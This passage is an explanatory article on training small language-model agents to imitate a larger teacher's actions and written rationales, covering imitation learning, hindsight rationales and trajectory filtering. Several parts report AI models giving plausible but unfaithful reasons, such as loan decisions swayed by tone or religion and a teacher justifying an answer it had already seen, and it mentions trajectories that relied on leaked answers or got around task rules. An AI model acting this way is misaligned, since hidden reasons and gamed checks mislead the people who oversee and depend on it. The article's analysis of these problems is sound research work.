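# Training small language-model agents on a larger model's actions and reasons

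## Small agents, action labels and rationales

In a language-model agent, a language model repeatedly receives an observation and chooses an action, which software carries out. The action may be a click on a web page, a call to a tool such as an order database, or a piece of code. Most agents run on very large models, which are expensive to operate. Developers can train a small model, the student, to imitate a large model, the teacher. The teacher works through many tasks, and the student learns to choose the actions that the teacher chose in the same situations. Many developers also have the teacher write a reason for each action. This text is called a rationale, whether or not the action depended on the stated reason.

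### The agent loop

An agent that handles refunds for an online shop receives a customer's request as its first observation. The model writes a rationale ("I need the purchase date before I can decide") and an action, a query to the order database. Software runs the query and returns a new observation showing that the order is 12 days old and the item cost $35. The model keeps writing rationales and actions in response to new observations until the case is closed. The full sequence of observations, rationales and actions in one attempt at a task is a trajectory. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of automated graders for such agents, lists the duties of a refund agent. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order before judging it, read the refund rules for the item and confirm eligibility before moving any money. It must then refund exactly the authorised amount, or escalate the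 case if the customer is not eligible.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the history at step t as hₜ = (q, o₀, a₀, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where q is the task, each o is an observation and each a is an action. The agent draws its next action from the policy π(aₜ | hₜ), which gives the probability of each possible action after that history. The policy is a trained language model, and an action is a stretch of text that the model produces piece by piece. A rationale changes nothing in the outside world, but it is added to the history, so later actions can depend on it.

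### Why use a small model

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user's agent. In 2025 that covered most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The paper estimates that serving a model with 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. Its main argument is that agents do narrow work that leaves most of a general model's abilities unused. A refund agent, for example, uses a handful of tools in a fixed format. *TinyLLM* (2025) adds that running the agent on the user's own device avoids network delays, continuing cloud bills and the need for a constant connection, and reduces the risk to private data.

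Small models seldom work well as agents without special training. In *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. With prompting alone, most of the models below 7 billion failed as agents, often because they wrote code that was incorrect or could not be parsed.

Training can change this considerably. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileLLM-R2*, describe a model from Meta with 2.5 billion parameters that needs 3.0 GiB of memory in compressed form. It solves 30.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults that an agent must repair over many steps. That is 15.3 percentage points more than the next best model in their comparison, which included models with up to 7.3 billion parameters. They also found that later training sharpened abilities the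 model could already express after its initial training on general text, but did not reliably add abilities it lacked. This limit applies to any form of imitation.

### Learning from action labels

Imitation learning is much older than language models. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, trace its simplest form, behavioural cloning, to work published in 1964. The training data pair each situation with the action an expert took in it. For an agent, the situation is the whole history up to that point, and the recorded action is the action label. Training adjusts the student's parameters to make the recorded action more probable in that situation. Training on action labels without rationales is action-only training.

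Action labels show what the teacher did and leave open why. Suppose that the shop accepts returns for 30 days and that the teacher approves the refund for the 12-day-old order. The training data contain hundreds of such decisions. By chance, every order that the teacher approved was under 30 days old and also cost under $50, while every order that it refused was both older and more expensive. Two rules then fit every label, and they part company only on orders of a kind that the data lack:

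| Order | In the training data? | Rule "under 30 days old" | Rule "costs under $50" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days old, $35 | Yes | Approve | Approve |
| 45 days old, $200 | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
| 12 days old, $200 | No | Approve | Refuse |
| 45 days old, $35 | No | Refuse | Approve |

A student that has learned the price rule gets a perfect score on the training data and on any test that draws new orders from the same source. More data of the same kind would not help. The error appears when somebody returns a $200 item after 12 days.

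In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. They trained such models for tasks in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and clinical risk prediction. Models that differed only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed that sets the starting parameters, could score similarly on the ordinary test but differently on tests designed to probe particular behaviour.

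Acting in a loop makes this problem worse, because an agent's past actions become part of its input. De Haan and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict the driver's braking very well from the light, so it learns to brake only when the light is already on, which is useless on the road. They reproduced the effect in simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the input. In Pong, the policy with this extra input predicted the expert's held-out actions more accurately but played worse. A language-model agent has its earlier actions in its history at every step, so accuracy on recorded actions is weak evidence that it has learned the right rule.

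### Plausible and faithful rationales

Suppose the teacher adds a rationale to the refund, such as "The order is 12 days old and the limit is 30 days, so I approve." A student trained to produce this sentence as well as the approval gets information that the label lacks. The rationale is based on the order's age, not its price, so the price rule no longer explains all the training data. This is the main reason to expect better generalisation, meaning success on tasks or environments that differ from those in the training data. Better generalisation is not guaranteed, because a student may learn to write about dates while still deciding by price.

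A second difficulty is that the teacher's rationale may not give the real reason for its action. Suppose the teacher was swayed by the customer's very polite tone and would have refused a rude customer with the same order, but still cites the 30 days. This rationale is plausible because it is accurate about the order, agrees with the shop's rules, and would be accepted by a supervisor as a good reason for the refund. It is not faithful, because it does not reflect what the teacher's action depended on.

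Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping plausibility and faithfulness strictly apart. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because the judge would trust it without good reason. They also argued that people cannot assess faithfulness by reading an explanation, because their judgement measures plausibility, and that faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses the distinction and describes testing faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and have to rely on indirect measures.

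Experiments have found cases similar to that of the polite customer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of loan applications meant to differ in only one feature. Two of Google's Gemma 3 models approved the formally worded version more often, by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The models cited tone as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs where the wording changed the decision. In another pair, one sentence about the applicant's religion changed the decision of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The model called the applicant's ratio of debt to income an insurmountable concern in one version and judged that good credit outweighed the same ratio in the other. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting may sometimes have changed more than the intended feature.

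Evidence from shop support is weaker. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) had four models handle returns from simulated customers in cases that the wording of Amazon's returns policy left open. Highly extraverted or neurotic customers tended to get slightly more of what they wanted, and agreeable ones slightly less. The correlations were tiny, at most 0.11, and they concern the outcomes, not the reasons given.

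An unfaithful rationale can still teach the student something correct. The sentence about 30 days states the shop's real rule, and the student may learn that rule from it even though the teacher acted on tone. The harm comes through the action labels. When a rude customer has a 12-day-old order, the same teacher refuses and again gives an acceptable-sounding reason. The student then trains on an action that breaks the rule, along with a rationale that hides the violation.

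### From human explanations to distillation

The first explanations used as training data came from people. Jacovi and Goldberg point to systems from 2008 and 2019 in which a separate component learned from such explanations to put a model's decision into words. The component's output didn't have to reflect how the model had reached its decision, so the explanations could be plausible but were not guaranteed to be faithful.

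Language models then began to produce reasoning before answering. Scratchpad (2021) trained a model on the intermediate steps of computations. Chain-of-thought prompting (2022) elicited similar steps from large models without further training. STaR (2022) fine-tuned a model on the rationales it had generated that led to correct answers. All three dealt with questions that had a single answer, with no environment to act in.

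*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) moved the reasoning into the agent loop by adding free text, called a thought, to the set of possible actions. A thought has no effect on the environment and returns no observation; it only adds to the context for later steps. People wrote the prompt examples by adding their thoughts to the actions they had taken. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM was given a few of these examples and continued the pattern on new tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best of six prompts with thoughts succeeded in 71% of games, against 45% for the best prompt with the thoughts removed. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the success rate was 40% with thoughts and 30.1% without. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, the gain was under two percentage points.

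A later study, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), attributes the performance in ALFWorld to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task, and finds that interleaving thoughts with actions was not the source. This finding applies to prompting and leaves open what happens when a model trains on thousands of trajectories that include thoughts.

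Yao and colleagues also ran an early version of that experiment. They trained PaLM models of 8 and 62 billion parameters on 3,000 model-generated trajectories that had ended in a correct answer. At these sizes, the thought-and-action format was the worst of four formats with prompting alone but the best after training. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on this format beat every prompted version of the 62-billion-parameter model.

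Training a small model (the student) on the output of a large one (the teacher) is called distillation. It spread quickly to rationales because, as Kang and colleagues note, reasoning written by human annotators is expensive to collect. Luo and colleagues describe how the practice developed. Orca and Distilling Step-by-Step trained students on a teacher's explanations of single answers. FireAct extended this to whole ReAct-style trajectories, collected across several tasks and prompting methods. In more recent work, the teacher comments on situations that the student's own actions created.

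### Three ways of obtaining rationales

The most direct way to collect both actions and rationales is to have the teacher explain its reasoning as it acts. Kang and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter teacher write a thought before each piece of code while working on 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 mathematics problems. They discarded the trajectories that ended in a wrong answer and trained students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on the rest. The 0.5-billion-parameter student matched a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on the teacher's reasoning without tools. Because both students had trained on written reasoning, this comparison is stronger evidence for learning to use tools than for training on rationales.

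Trajectories of this kind contain only the situations that the teacher gets into. A student that fails to look up the order soon gets an error message that no training example covers, and one mistake leads to another. In the worst case, the total error of a cloned policy grows with the square of the number of steps. The remedy is to have the teacher correct the student. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, mixed turns by the student with turns by a 30-billion-parameter teacher. For every situation, they recorded the teacher's choice of action as the label, even when the student's action was the one carried out. The label could include reasoning as well as a tool call. Students of 4 and 8 billion parameters reached 27.3% and 29.8% on SWE-bench Verified, 3.9 and 3.6 points above the strongest other training method tested. This method requires the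 teacher to be available throughout training.

Finally, the teacher can explain an action already on record. A shop may have years of decisions by human staff, or logs from an older agent, with no reasons attached. The teacher reads a case in which a clerk approved a refund and writes a hindsight rationale, an explanation of why that was right. The annotators for ReAct also added thoughts to actions already taken, but they were explaining their own choices, while the teacher is explaining someone else's and may give the wrong reason. For example, if the clerk approved the refund because the customer was polite, but the log records only a 12-day-old order and an approval, the teacher will probably cite the 30-day limit.

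## Prompting the larger model to act and give its reasons

In the most direct method, the teacher works through each task and writes a thought before every action. Developers supply a description of the task and its tools, an instruction to write thoughts, software that runs the actions and a way to check the result. They need only the teacher's text, so they can also copy the behaviour of commercial models whose parameters are secret, as Luo and colleagues point out.

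### From prompt to training record

For the refund agent, the prompt could read:

> You handle refund requests for an online shop. You have four tools:
>
> find_order(order number) returns the item, price, purchase date and customer.
> read_rules(item) returns the refund rules for that item.
> issue_refund(order number, amount) pays the customer.
> escalate(order number, reason) passes the case to a human.
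>
> Work in steps. In each step, first write a Thought that explains what you know and what you will do next. Then write one Action, a single tool call, and stop. You will receive the result as an Observation. Look up the order before you judge it, and never repeat a call with the same arguments.
>
> Request: "Hello, I'd like to return the lamp from order 1042."

The software has to stop the teacher after each action and insert the real result, because otherwise the model may continue writing and invent one. One run might leave this record:

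| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the purchase date and the price before I can decide. | find_order(1042) | Desk lamp, $35, bought 12 days ago, customer matches |
| 2 | Some items have special rules, so I should check this one. | read_rules(desk lamp) | Full refund within 30 days |
| 3 | The order is 12 days old and the limit is 30 days, so I approve. | issue_refund(1042, 35) | $35 refunded |

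Kang and colleagues used a prompt of this type from an open-source library, with short pieces of Python code as the actions. The prompt requires a thought in every step and forbids repeated calls. It also forbids putting a search and a call that depends on its result in the same piece of code, since the model can't predict what the search will return. The teacher's prompt includes a few worked examples, which the student's prompt omits because the student has learned the format in training.

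Developers next filter the trajectories by outcome and discard those that fail. For the refund, a program can check that the shop's records show a payment of $35 on order 1042 and no other change. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final answer with the known one. Many developers also check the form of a trajectory. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains agents for data analysis, drops trajectories that contain malformed tool calls, lack a final answer, or include more pieces of code that failed to run than pieces that ran. It deliberately keeps a small share of trajectories in which the teacher made a mistake and recovered.

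Filtering by outcome makes the training data easier than the original tasks. Kang and colleagues collected 3,000 trajectories, one per question, and about 2,000 passed. With the standard agent prompt, their teacher solved 78.4% of the medium mathematics problems and 58.4% of the hard ones, so filtering removed a larger share of the trajectories for hard problems.

### Agent distillation with search and code

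Kang and colleagues gave their teacher a Wikipedia search tool and a Python interpreter. They tested the students on eight benchmarks, four factual and four mathematical. The training questions came from two of these benchmarks, and the other six were new to the students.

Kang and colleagues found that acting as an agent made the teacher worse at mathematics. It solved 71.1% of the hard training problems when it reasoned step by step without tools, compared with 58.4% as an agent. Its ordinary step-by-step answers tended to begin with a plan, while its thoughts as an agent often went straight to a calculation. The researchers therefore asked the teacher for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and kept only the first step. They then asked it to act as an agent, with this step already in place as the beginning of its first thought. This "first-thought prefix" raised the teacher's score on the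 hard problems to 67.1%. Training students on the new trajectories raised their average scores over the eight benchmarks by 0.7 to 2.4 points, and the students did not need the prefix themselves.

The prefix had a drawback on factual questions, where students trained with it searched less and relied more on memory. One question was who had founded the city where the founder of geometry lived. A student trained with the prefix named Euclid from memory, searched for where Euclid had lived, and found an article about Euclid, Ohio. It answered "Moses Cleaveland", a surveyor who named the area. A student trained without the prefix first searched for the founder of geometry, then for his home, which led it to Alexandria and Alexander the Great. How a teacher's thoughts begin can therefore affect what the student does, although the prefix may also have changed the teacher's later actions.

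Small students often write code that doesn't run, so Kang and colleagues also changed how the finished student chooses its actions. At each step, they had it produce eight versions of its thought and action, ran all eight, removed those that caused errors and chose an action whose result agreed with the majority. This works for searches and calculations, which can be repeated without harm, but a refund agent could not try out eight payments.

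The main comparison was with students that had learned from the same teacher's step-by-step reasoning but had no tools. Some of these students also received documents retrieved from Wikipedia in advance. The table gives average scores over the eight benchmarks:

| Student's parameters | Reasoning text only | Reasoning text and retrieved documents | Agent trajectories | Agent trajectories, first-thought prefix and eight samples |
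|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 13.6 | 15.9 | 19.2 | 21.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 21.2 | 24.6 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
| 3 billion | 27.7 | 28.5 | 33.6 | 36.6 |
| 7 billion | 33.5 | 32.1 | 39.9 | 42.6 |

The largest student beat the 32-billion-parameter teacher when the teacher reasoned without tools (39.5), but not when it acted as an agent (46.0). The exception was MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, on which the 3- and 7-billion-parameter students did better with reasoning text alone. Kang and colleagues suggest that Qwen's developers had already trained these models heavily on written solutions to such problems.

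As none of these students trained on actions alone, the table can't show how much of the gain came from the thoughts.

### When the student leaves the teacher's path

A student trained only on the teacher's trajectories can make a mistake that leads to situations outside them, and then make more mistakes. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a 2011 derivation of how these errors add up. Let ε be the highest probability, at any one step, that the student departs from the teacher's choice in situations from the teacher's trajectories. The probability that it has departed at least once before step t is then at most (t − 1)ε. After that, the student may face unfamiliar situations, and in the worst case it gets every later step wrong. Summing (t − 1)ε over a task of H steps gives at most εH(H − 1)/2 more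 wrong steps than the teacher would make. With ε = 0.02, this is 0.9 extra wrong steps in a 10-step task and 3.8 in a 20-step task.

If the probability of a departure is at most ε in the situations the student gets into, the total is at most εH, which is 0.2 and 0.4 in the same two tasks. This is the reason for training on the student's own situations. The smaller bound assumes that training makes the student reliable in these situations and that the teacher acts as well there as on its own path. Lyu and colleagues therefore call it conditional and say that their method reduces compounding errors but does not eliminate them.

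In Lyu and colleagues' method, the student first learns the format from a small set of trajectories by a 72-billion-parameter teacher, then attempts new tasks alone. When its final answer is wrong, the teacher reads the whole trajectory, finds the earliest error and writes a new thought and action for that step. The student continues from there. In one geometry problem, the student picked the wrong pair of equal angles in an isosceles triangle. The teacher rewrote that step, and the student solved the problem. If the student makes another mistake, the teacher corrects that one too, for up to five attempts per task. Lyu and colleagues train only on corrected trajectories that reach the right answer, which removes many of the teacher's bad corrections.

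Most tasks needed one correction, which took on average 811 tokens (pieces of text of roughly a word or less) for a mathematics problem and 1,260 for a search task. The method of Li and colleagues, by contrast, requires an action from the teacher in every situation. Reading the complete trajectory also helps the teacher recognise errors that only show up several steps later.

A student with 7 billion parameters averaged 43.0 over eight benchmarks after plain imitation of the teacher, and 46.1 after training on corrected trajectories for the same number of tasks. Lyu and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, in which the student tries many solutions and training reinforces those that earn a reward. Their version starts each attempt just before the student's original error, and gives a large reward for a correct final answer and a smaller one for matching the teacher's correction. The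 student then scored 52.3, slightly above the teacher's 51.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning after plain imitation reached 48.2. The corrections alone account for 3.1 of the 9.3 points gained over imitation. The pattern was similar for an 8-billion-parameter student on four benchmarks of long web searches, a type of task absent from the training data. That student scored 22.8 with imitation, 25.4 with corrected trajectories and 30.5 with reinforcement learning.

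### Failed trajectories and repeated actions

On difficult tasks, keeping only the successful trajectories can discard most of the data. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) worked with about 25,000 trajectories in which an agent tried to fix software bugs. In 61% of them, the final fix failed the tests. They read 20 trajectories by hand and found that even in the failed ones, at most 24% of the steps were mistakes.

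They had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, act as a critic and mark each step as good, unnecessary or harmful. In failed trajectories, they left the harmful steps in the history but did not train the student to produce them. The student can then learn what the teacher did after a mistake without learning to make the mistake. They tested the method on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training data | Faults repaired |
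|---|---|
| No training on trajectories | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed trajectories, all steps | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failed trajectories, without imitating harmful steps | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successful trajectories | 30.9% |
| Both sets, all steps | 28.5% |
| Both sets, without imitating harmful steps in the failed set | 32.2% |
| Both sets, without imitating harmful steps in either set | 29.4% |

Training on failed trajectories alone produced most of the improvement over the untrained model. These trajectories apparently also contained much of what the student needed, such as how to search a code base and run tests. The best method beat the usual filter by 1.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. The student had 32 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether a small student would benefit equally.

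The critic was not very accurate. On steps that people had also labelled, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and about 40% of the steps it flagged as harmful were not harmful. In successful trajectories, it flagged 4.1% of the steps, which a filter by outcome would keep. But the student did worse when Slinko and colleagues excluded those steps too, possibly because some of them were useful.

Another side effect of training on successful trajectories is that students often get stuck, repeating the same failed search or piece of code. In *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*, Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026) measured this by comparing the thought and action at each step with those at every earlier step. The repetition score is the largest overlap in wording, from 0 to 1. Students repeated themselves much more than their teacher, GPT-4.1,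 and the difference grew with smaller models and longer trajectories. In places the score came close to 0.9. Students repeated themselves even on questions from the training data.

In one example, a 4-billion-parameter student wrote that its first search had failed, then issued nearly the same search again. It had learned to write the kind of thought that should lead to a new approach, but its action did not follow from that thought.

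Cao and colleagues let the trained student attempt each training question again and compared its trajectory with the teacher's. Further training makes the teacher's trajectory more probable than the student's, by a margin that depends on how badly the student did:

f = c₀ · (α · max(0, ΔS) + (1 − α) · w)

Here ΔS is the student's average repetition score minus the teacher's, w is 1 if the student's and teacher's final answers differ and 0 otherwise, c₀ sets the overall size of the margin, and α, usually 0.5, balances repetition against wrong answers. A repetitive trajectory with a wrong answer gets the strongest correction.

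Across eight students of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 4.7 percentage points higher than with plain imitation on the benchmarks used for training, and 4.9 points higher on others. The students also used 20.7% fewer tokens. The other benchmarks also tested mathematics and factual search, so the gain does not show that students would perform well on different kinds of task.

Cao and colleagues also tried simpler remedies. Having the teacher shorten its long trajectories, from about five steps to fewer than three, hardly changed accuracy. Retraining students on their own trajectories that ended in a correct answer did not improve average accuracy, and it increased repetition in all four tests. Even a very repetitive trajectory can end in a correct answer, so a student trained on trajectories selected only by outcome can learn the repetition too.

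### Comparison with human annotation

Machine-made trajectories are cheap. *Explorer* (2025) reports a cost of $0.28 per successful web trajectory. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports $0.47 per desktop task, with an average of 17 steps, and *AgentSynth* (2025) reports $0.60 per task built from several smaller ones. *Fara-7B* (2025) estimates about $1 for around 19 steps with expensive models, including checking the result.

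The price of human work depends heavily on wages and the length of the task. *AgentSynth* assumes wages of $2 to $25 an hour and finds its own method much cheaper than human work for long, complex tasks. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates the cost of having people mark the errors in an existing trajectory. In one earlier project, a first annotator spent 35 minutes on each trajectory and four others spent 20 minutes each checking the labels, which comes to about $38 at $20 an hour. A second project needed about 27.5 minutes per trajectory, or $9.20. These figures do not include carrying out the task or writing a reason for each action. The critic used by Slinko and colleagues cost $660 for 5,000 trajectories, or 13 cents each, but missed most of the harmful steps that people had found.

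The pipeline behind *Fara-7B* produced 145,000 trajectories on 70,000 websites, a range that would be very expensive to cover by hand. But *Activity Frames* (2026) notes that a synthetic trajectory exists only where the model can complete the task. Routines that require a login and private data are therefore under-represented. A shop's staff handle these routines every day, but a teacher model would need access to customer accounts or a realistic copy of them. Existing records of staff decisions can fill part of this gap if a model adds rationales in hindsight.

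Both sources contain errors. *Explorer* notes that human annotation requires trained workers and continuous quality monitoring. A teacher model applies the same format every time, but if it misreads one of the shop's rules, it will probably repeat the mistake in hundreds of similar cases. An outcome check catches this only if whoever wrote the expected results understood the rule.

### Poor reasons for successful actions

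Filtering records by outcome does not check the teacher's thoughts. Suppose that in step 3 of the refund record the teacher had written, "The lamp was cheap, so I approve." The record would still pass because the payment would be correct, even though the thought explicitly teaches the student the price rule.

In the student-centred method of Lyu and colleagues, the teacher's prompt for finding the student's error includes the correct answer. The prompt for rewriting the step includes an instruction not to act as though correcting a mistake. In one example, the student had to name the award that the performer of "Smoke on the Water" had earned. It found that members of Deep Purple had won an Ivor Novello Award and gave this as its answer, but the expected answer was the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame. In the thought for the rewritten step, the teacher described the band's induction into the Hall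 of Fame as its most significant award and proposed a search to confirm it. The search confirmed it, the student gave the expected answer, and the trajectory passed.

The question did not specify the most significant award, and members of the band had also won the award that the student gave as its answer. The teacher probably chose the Hall of Fame because it had seen the expected answer. A student trained on this record learns to justify a choice that the question doesn't support.

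Some developers therefore review the steps as well as the result. *ClawTrack* (2026) warns that filtering by outcome can't separate sound reasoning from luck. It has a model write criteria for each task and score every step, and it keeps a trajectory only if the outcome is correct and the average score is at least 0.65. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) uses a GPT-5.6 model as the reviewer. It rejects trajectories that relied on leaked answers or got around the rules of the task, even if they succeeded, and it can keep failed ones that show useful diagnosis and recovery.

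A reviewer given the shop's rules could reject the sentence about the cheap lamp. But if the customer's politeness influenced the teacher's decision and the teacher cited the 30-day limit instead, the reviewer would have no grounds to reject the response, because the refund and the written reason would both be correct.

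## Writing reasons for actions already recorded

Records other than shop logs also contain actions without reasons. A tutorial video shows where somebody clicked, and a program that solves tasks in a simulator leaves only a list of moves. Datasets made for training agents often lack reasons too. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares eight existing sets of web and phone trajectories. Four had no rationales, and AndroidControl, with 75,000 steps, averaged 11 tokens of reasoning per step.

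A teacher can add rationales to such records in two ways. It can write hindsight rationales after seeing the recorded actions. It can also write action-blind rationales, for which it sees only the situation, writes a reason and chooses an action. Developers then keep the reason if the chosen action matches the recorded one.

### The answer as a hint

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of hindsight to STaR ("self-taught reasoner", 2022). STaR trains a model on its own successful rationales. When the model gets a question wrong, developers show it the correct answer as a hint, ask for a rationale that leads there, and train the model on that rationale too. Without the hint, the training data would contain only questions the model could already solve.

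STaR gave the model the correct answer as a hint only after the model had failed. For agents, the recorded action takes the place of the answer, and most developers show it to the teacher at every step, including steps the teacher could have got right without it.

### Prompts that show the action

*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) recorded two people doing 312 tasks on Windows computers in one day. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then added a thought to each action in turn. It was given the task, the earlier actions with the thoughts it had written for them, the current action, and a screenshot taken just before it. Red marks on the screenshot showed where the person had clicked or dragged.

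Claude's instructions are to "recreate your thought process behind a specific action". The prompt lists points to consider, such as what is on the screen, whether the previous action worked, and how much of the task remains. Claude must not mention the red marks and must write as if the action had not happened yet. If a clerk had refunded $35 for a lamp, a prompt like this might produce "The order is 12 days old and the limit is 30 days, so I can refund the full price." A reader could not tell that the writer already knew about the refund.

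He and colleagues trained a model with 72 billion parameters on these trajectories. Its success rate on 141 Windows tasks rose only from 14.9% to 17.2%. They then showed Claude the situation at each recorded step, without the person's action, and collected nine new pairs of thought and action. These actions did not have to match the recorded one, because a computer task can usually be done in several ways. Training on the original and new pairs together raised the success rate to 36.0%. The resulting agent, PC Agent-E, outperformed Claude, which succeeded on 32.6% of the tasks.

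In the new pairs, Claude was explaining its own choices, so the thoughts were not hindsight rationales. The second dataset was also about ten times larger than the first, so this doesn't show that hindsight was the first dataset's weakness. The gain was also much smaller for a small student. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 5.0% to 6.4% with the full dataset.

*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) started from 39,000 YouTube tutorials. One model found the moments when the presenter clicked, typed or scrolled, and another worked out details such as the click's position. GPT-5 then wrote an "inner monologue" for each of about 1.5 million steps. The prompt specifies four to eight first-person sentences covering the presenter's aim, the reason for acting now and what to check next.

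Besides the action, GPT-5 received the screen from just after it and a transcript of what the presenter said from a minute before the action until a minute after. Its instructions include summarizing what changes on the screen, so a monologue can contain information that an agent would not have when choosing the action. A student model trained on such text may become too confident about what its next click will do.

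The presenter's speech can help a rationale match the real reason for an action. A presenter who says "I'm opening the settings to turn off notifications" gives a reason that a log of clicks would not contain. Lu and colleagues have GPT-5 treat speech as a weak hint and follow the images if the two conflict.

A more basic problem is that many of the reconstructed actions were wrong. Reviewers checked 500 of them and judged that 65.8% would plausibly have produced the change on the screen. By that estimate, about a third of the monologues may explain something the presenter did not do. Even a plausible reason from GPT-5 for a misplaced click cannot reflect a decision the presenter made.

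Training on the videos still helped. Lu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student on them and then on cleaner human trajectories. It completed 14.1% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, while a student trained on the human trajectories alone completed 9.3%. They did not train a student on the video data without the monologues, so the gain may have come mostly from the additional actions and screenshots.

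Yang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write reasons for the recorded actions in public web and phone data. Their prompt includes the recorded action as a "reference action", and a red circle on the screenshot marks its target. GPT-4.1 must explain why it would take this action "without referring to it". It also must not cite the action or the circle as a justification, because "they are outcomes of hindsight".

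In one example, a phone user wants to know the botanical name of the ihi plant, and the recorded action is a tap on a search bar. The rationale is that the plant app is open, the bar is labeled "Type a plant name", and activating it will make it possible to type "ihi". This is a good reason, and a model could have found it from the screen without seeing the action.

Unlike the other two prompts, this one lets the model choose a different action if it has good enough reason. This matters when the recorded action is a mistake, because a model that must defend every action has to invent an excuse for it. The rules against citing the action affect only the wording, so the action can still influence which facts the model selects. For example, if the clerk had refused to refund the lamp, the teacher would have looked for a reason to refuse.

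### Questions, checks and sub-goals

Two earlier projects used more structured explanations. In *Embodied CoT Distillation From LLM To Off-the-shelf Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024) worked with 312 expert trajectories from ALFRED, a simulation of household tasks. In their system, DeDer, a large model answers seven questions about each recorded action. The questions cover the goal, the relevant objects, which of those objects are in view, the possible actions, the actions so far, the remaining steps and the most effective action now. The model then checks whether the recorded action follows from the seven answers alone. If it doesn't, the model answers the questions again with new examples in its prompt.

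This check is meant to reject rationales that do not support the action, but the last question makes it easy to pass. In Choi and colleagues' example, the recorded action is "go to the stove-burner", and the last answer is that the most efficient behaviour now is to move to the stove-burner. The action follows from that answer even if the other six are irrelevant. A stricter check would leave out the last answer.

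The student consisted of two very small models, one that wrote the rationales and one that used them to choose an action. With Google's PaLM as the teacher, it completed 46.5% of tasks in which the objects had moved or the rooms were new. The rate fell to 39.6% when Choi and colleagues used a simpler prompt with fixed examples and no check. With GPT-3 as the teacher, the figures were 42.2% and 38.6%. Because the prompt and the check changed together, the effect of the check alone is unknown.

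*Sub-goal Distillation* (Hashemzadeh, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) limited each explanation to naming a sub-goal. The study used ScienceWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out simple science experiments. A large model read an expert's complete trajectory, divided it into segments and labeled each segment with a sub-goal. For example, it labeled the segment containing "open door to kitchen" and "go to kitchen" as navigate_to(kitchen).

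Some trajectories had more than 100 actions, and the large model sometimes left actions out or added new ones. Hashemzadeh and colleagues compared the model's list of actions with the original and found the smallest set of edits that would make the two identical. They deleted the added actions and asked the model for new sub-goals to cover the missing ones, so the original actions remained unchanged.

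One small model then learned to produce the next sub-goal, and another learned to choose actions that would achieve it. This 770-million-parameter agent scored 16.7 percentage points higher than one trained by standard imitation of the actions alone. The comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of rationales than the ones above, although splitting the agent into two models may also have helped.

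One task was to change water's state of matter, which an agent can do by freezing or boiling it. The large model could see from the later actions that the expert had put the pot in the freezer, so it could label that segment Freeze(water, metal pot). The label gives the purpose of the actions, but not the reason for freezing the water instead of boiling it. A short label like this leaves less room for invented reasons than a paragraph of supposed thoughts.

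### Reasons that fit by coincidence

Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-TARS*, used hindsight rationales and then criticised them. UI-TARS is an agent from ByteDance that operates computers and phones from screenshots. To add reasons to recorded trajectories, its developers first generated each thought from the history and the action:

tₙ = VLM(task, (o₁, t₁, a₁), …, (oₙ₋₁, tₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁), oₙ, aₙ)

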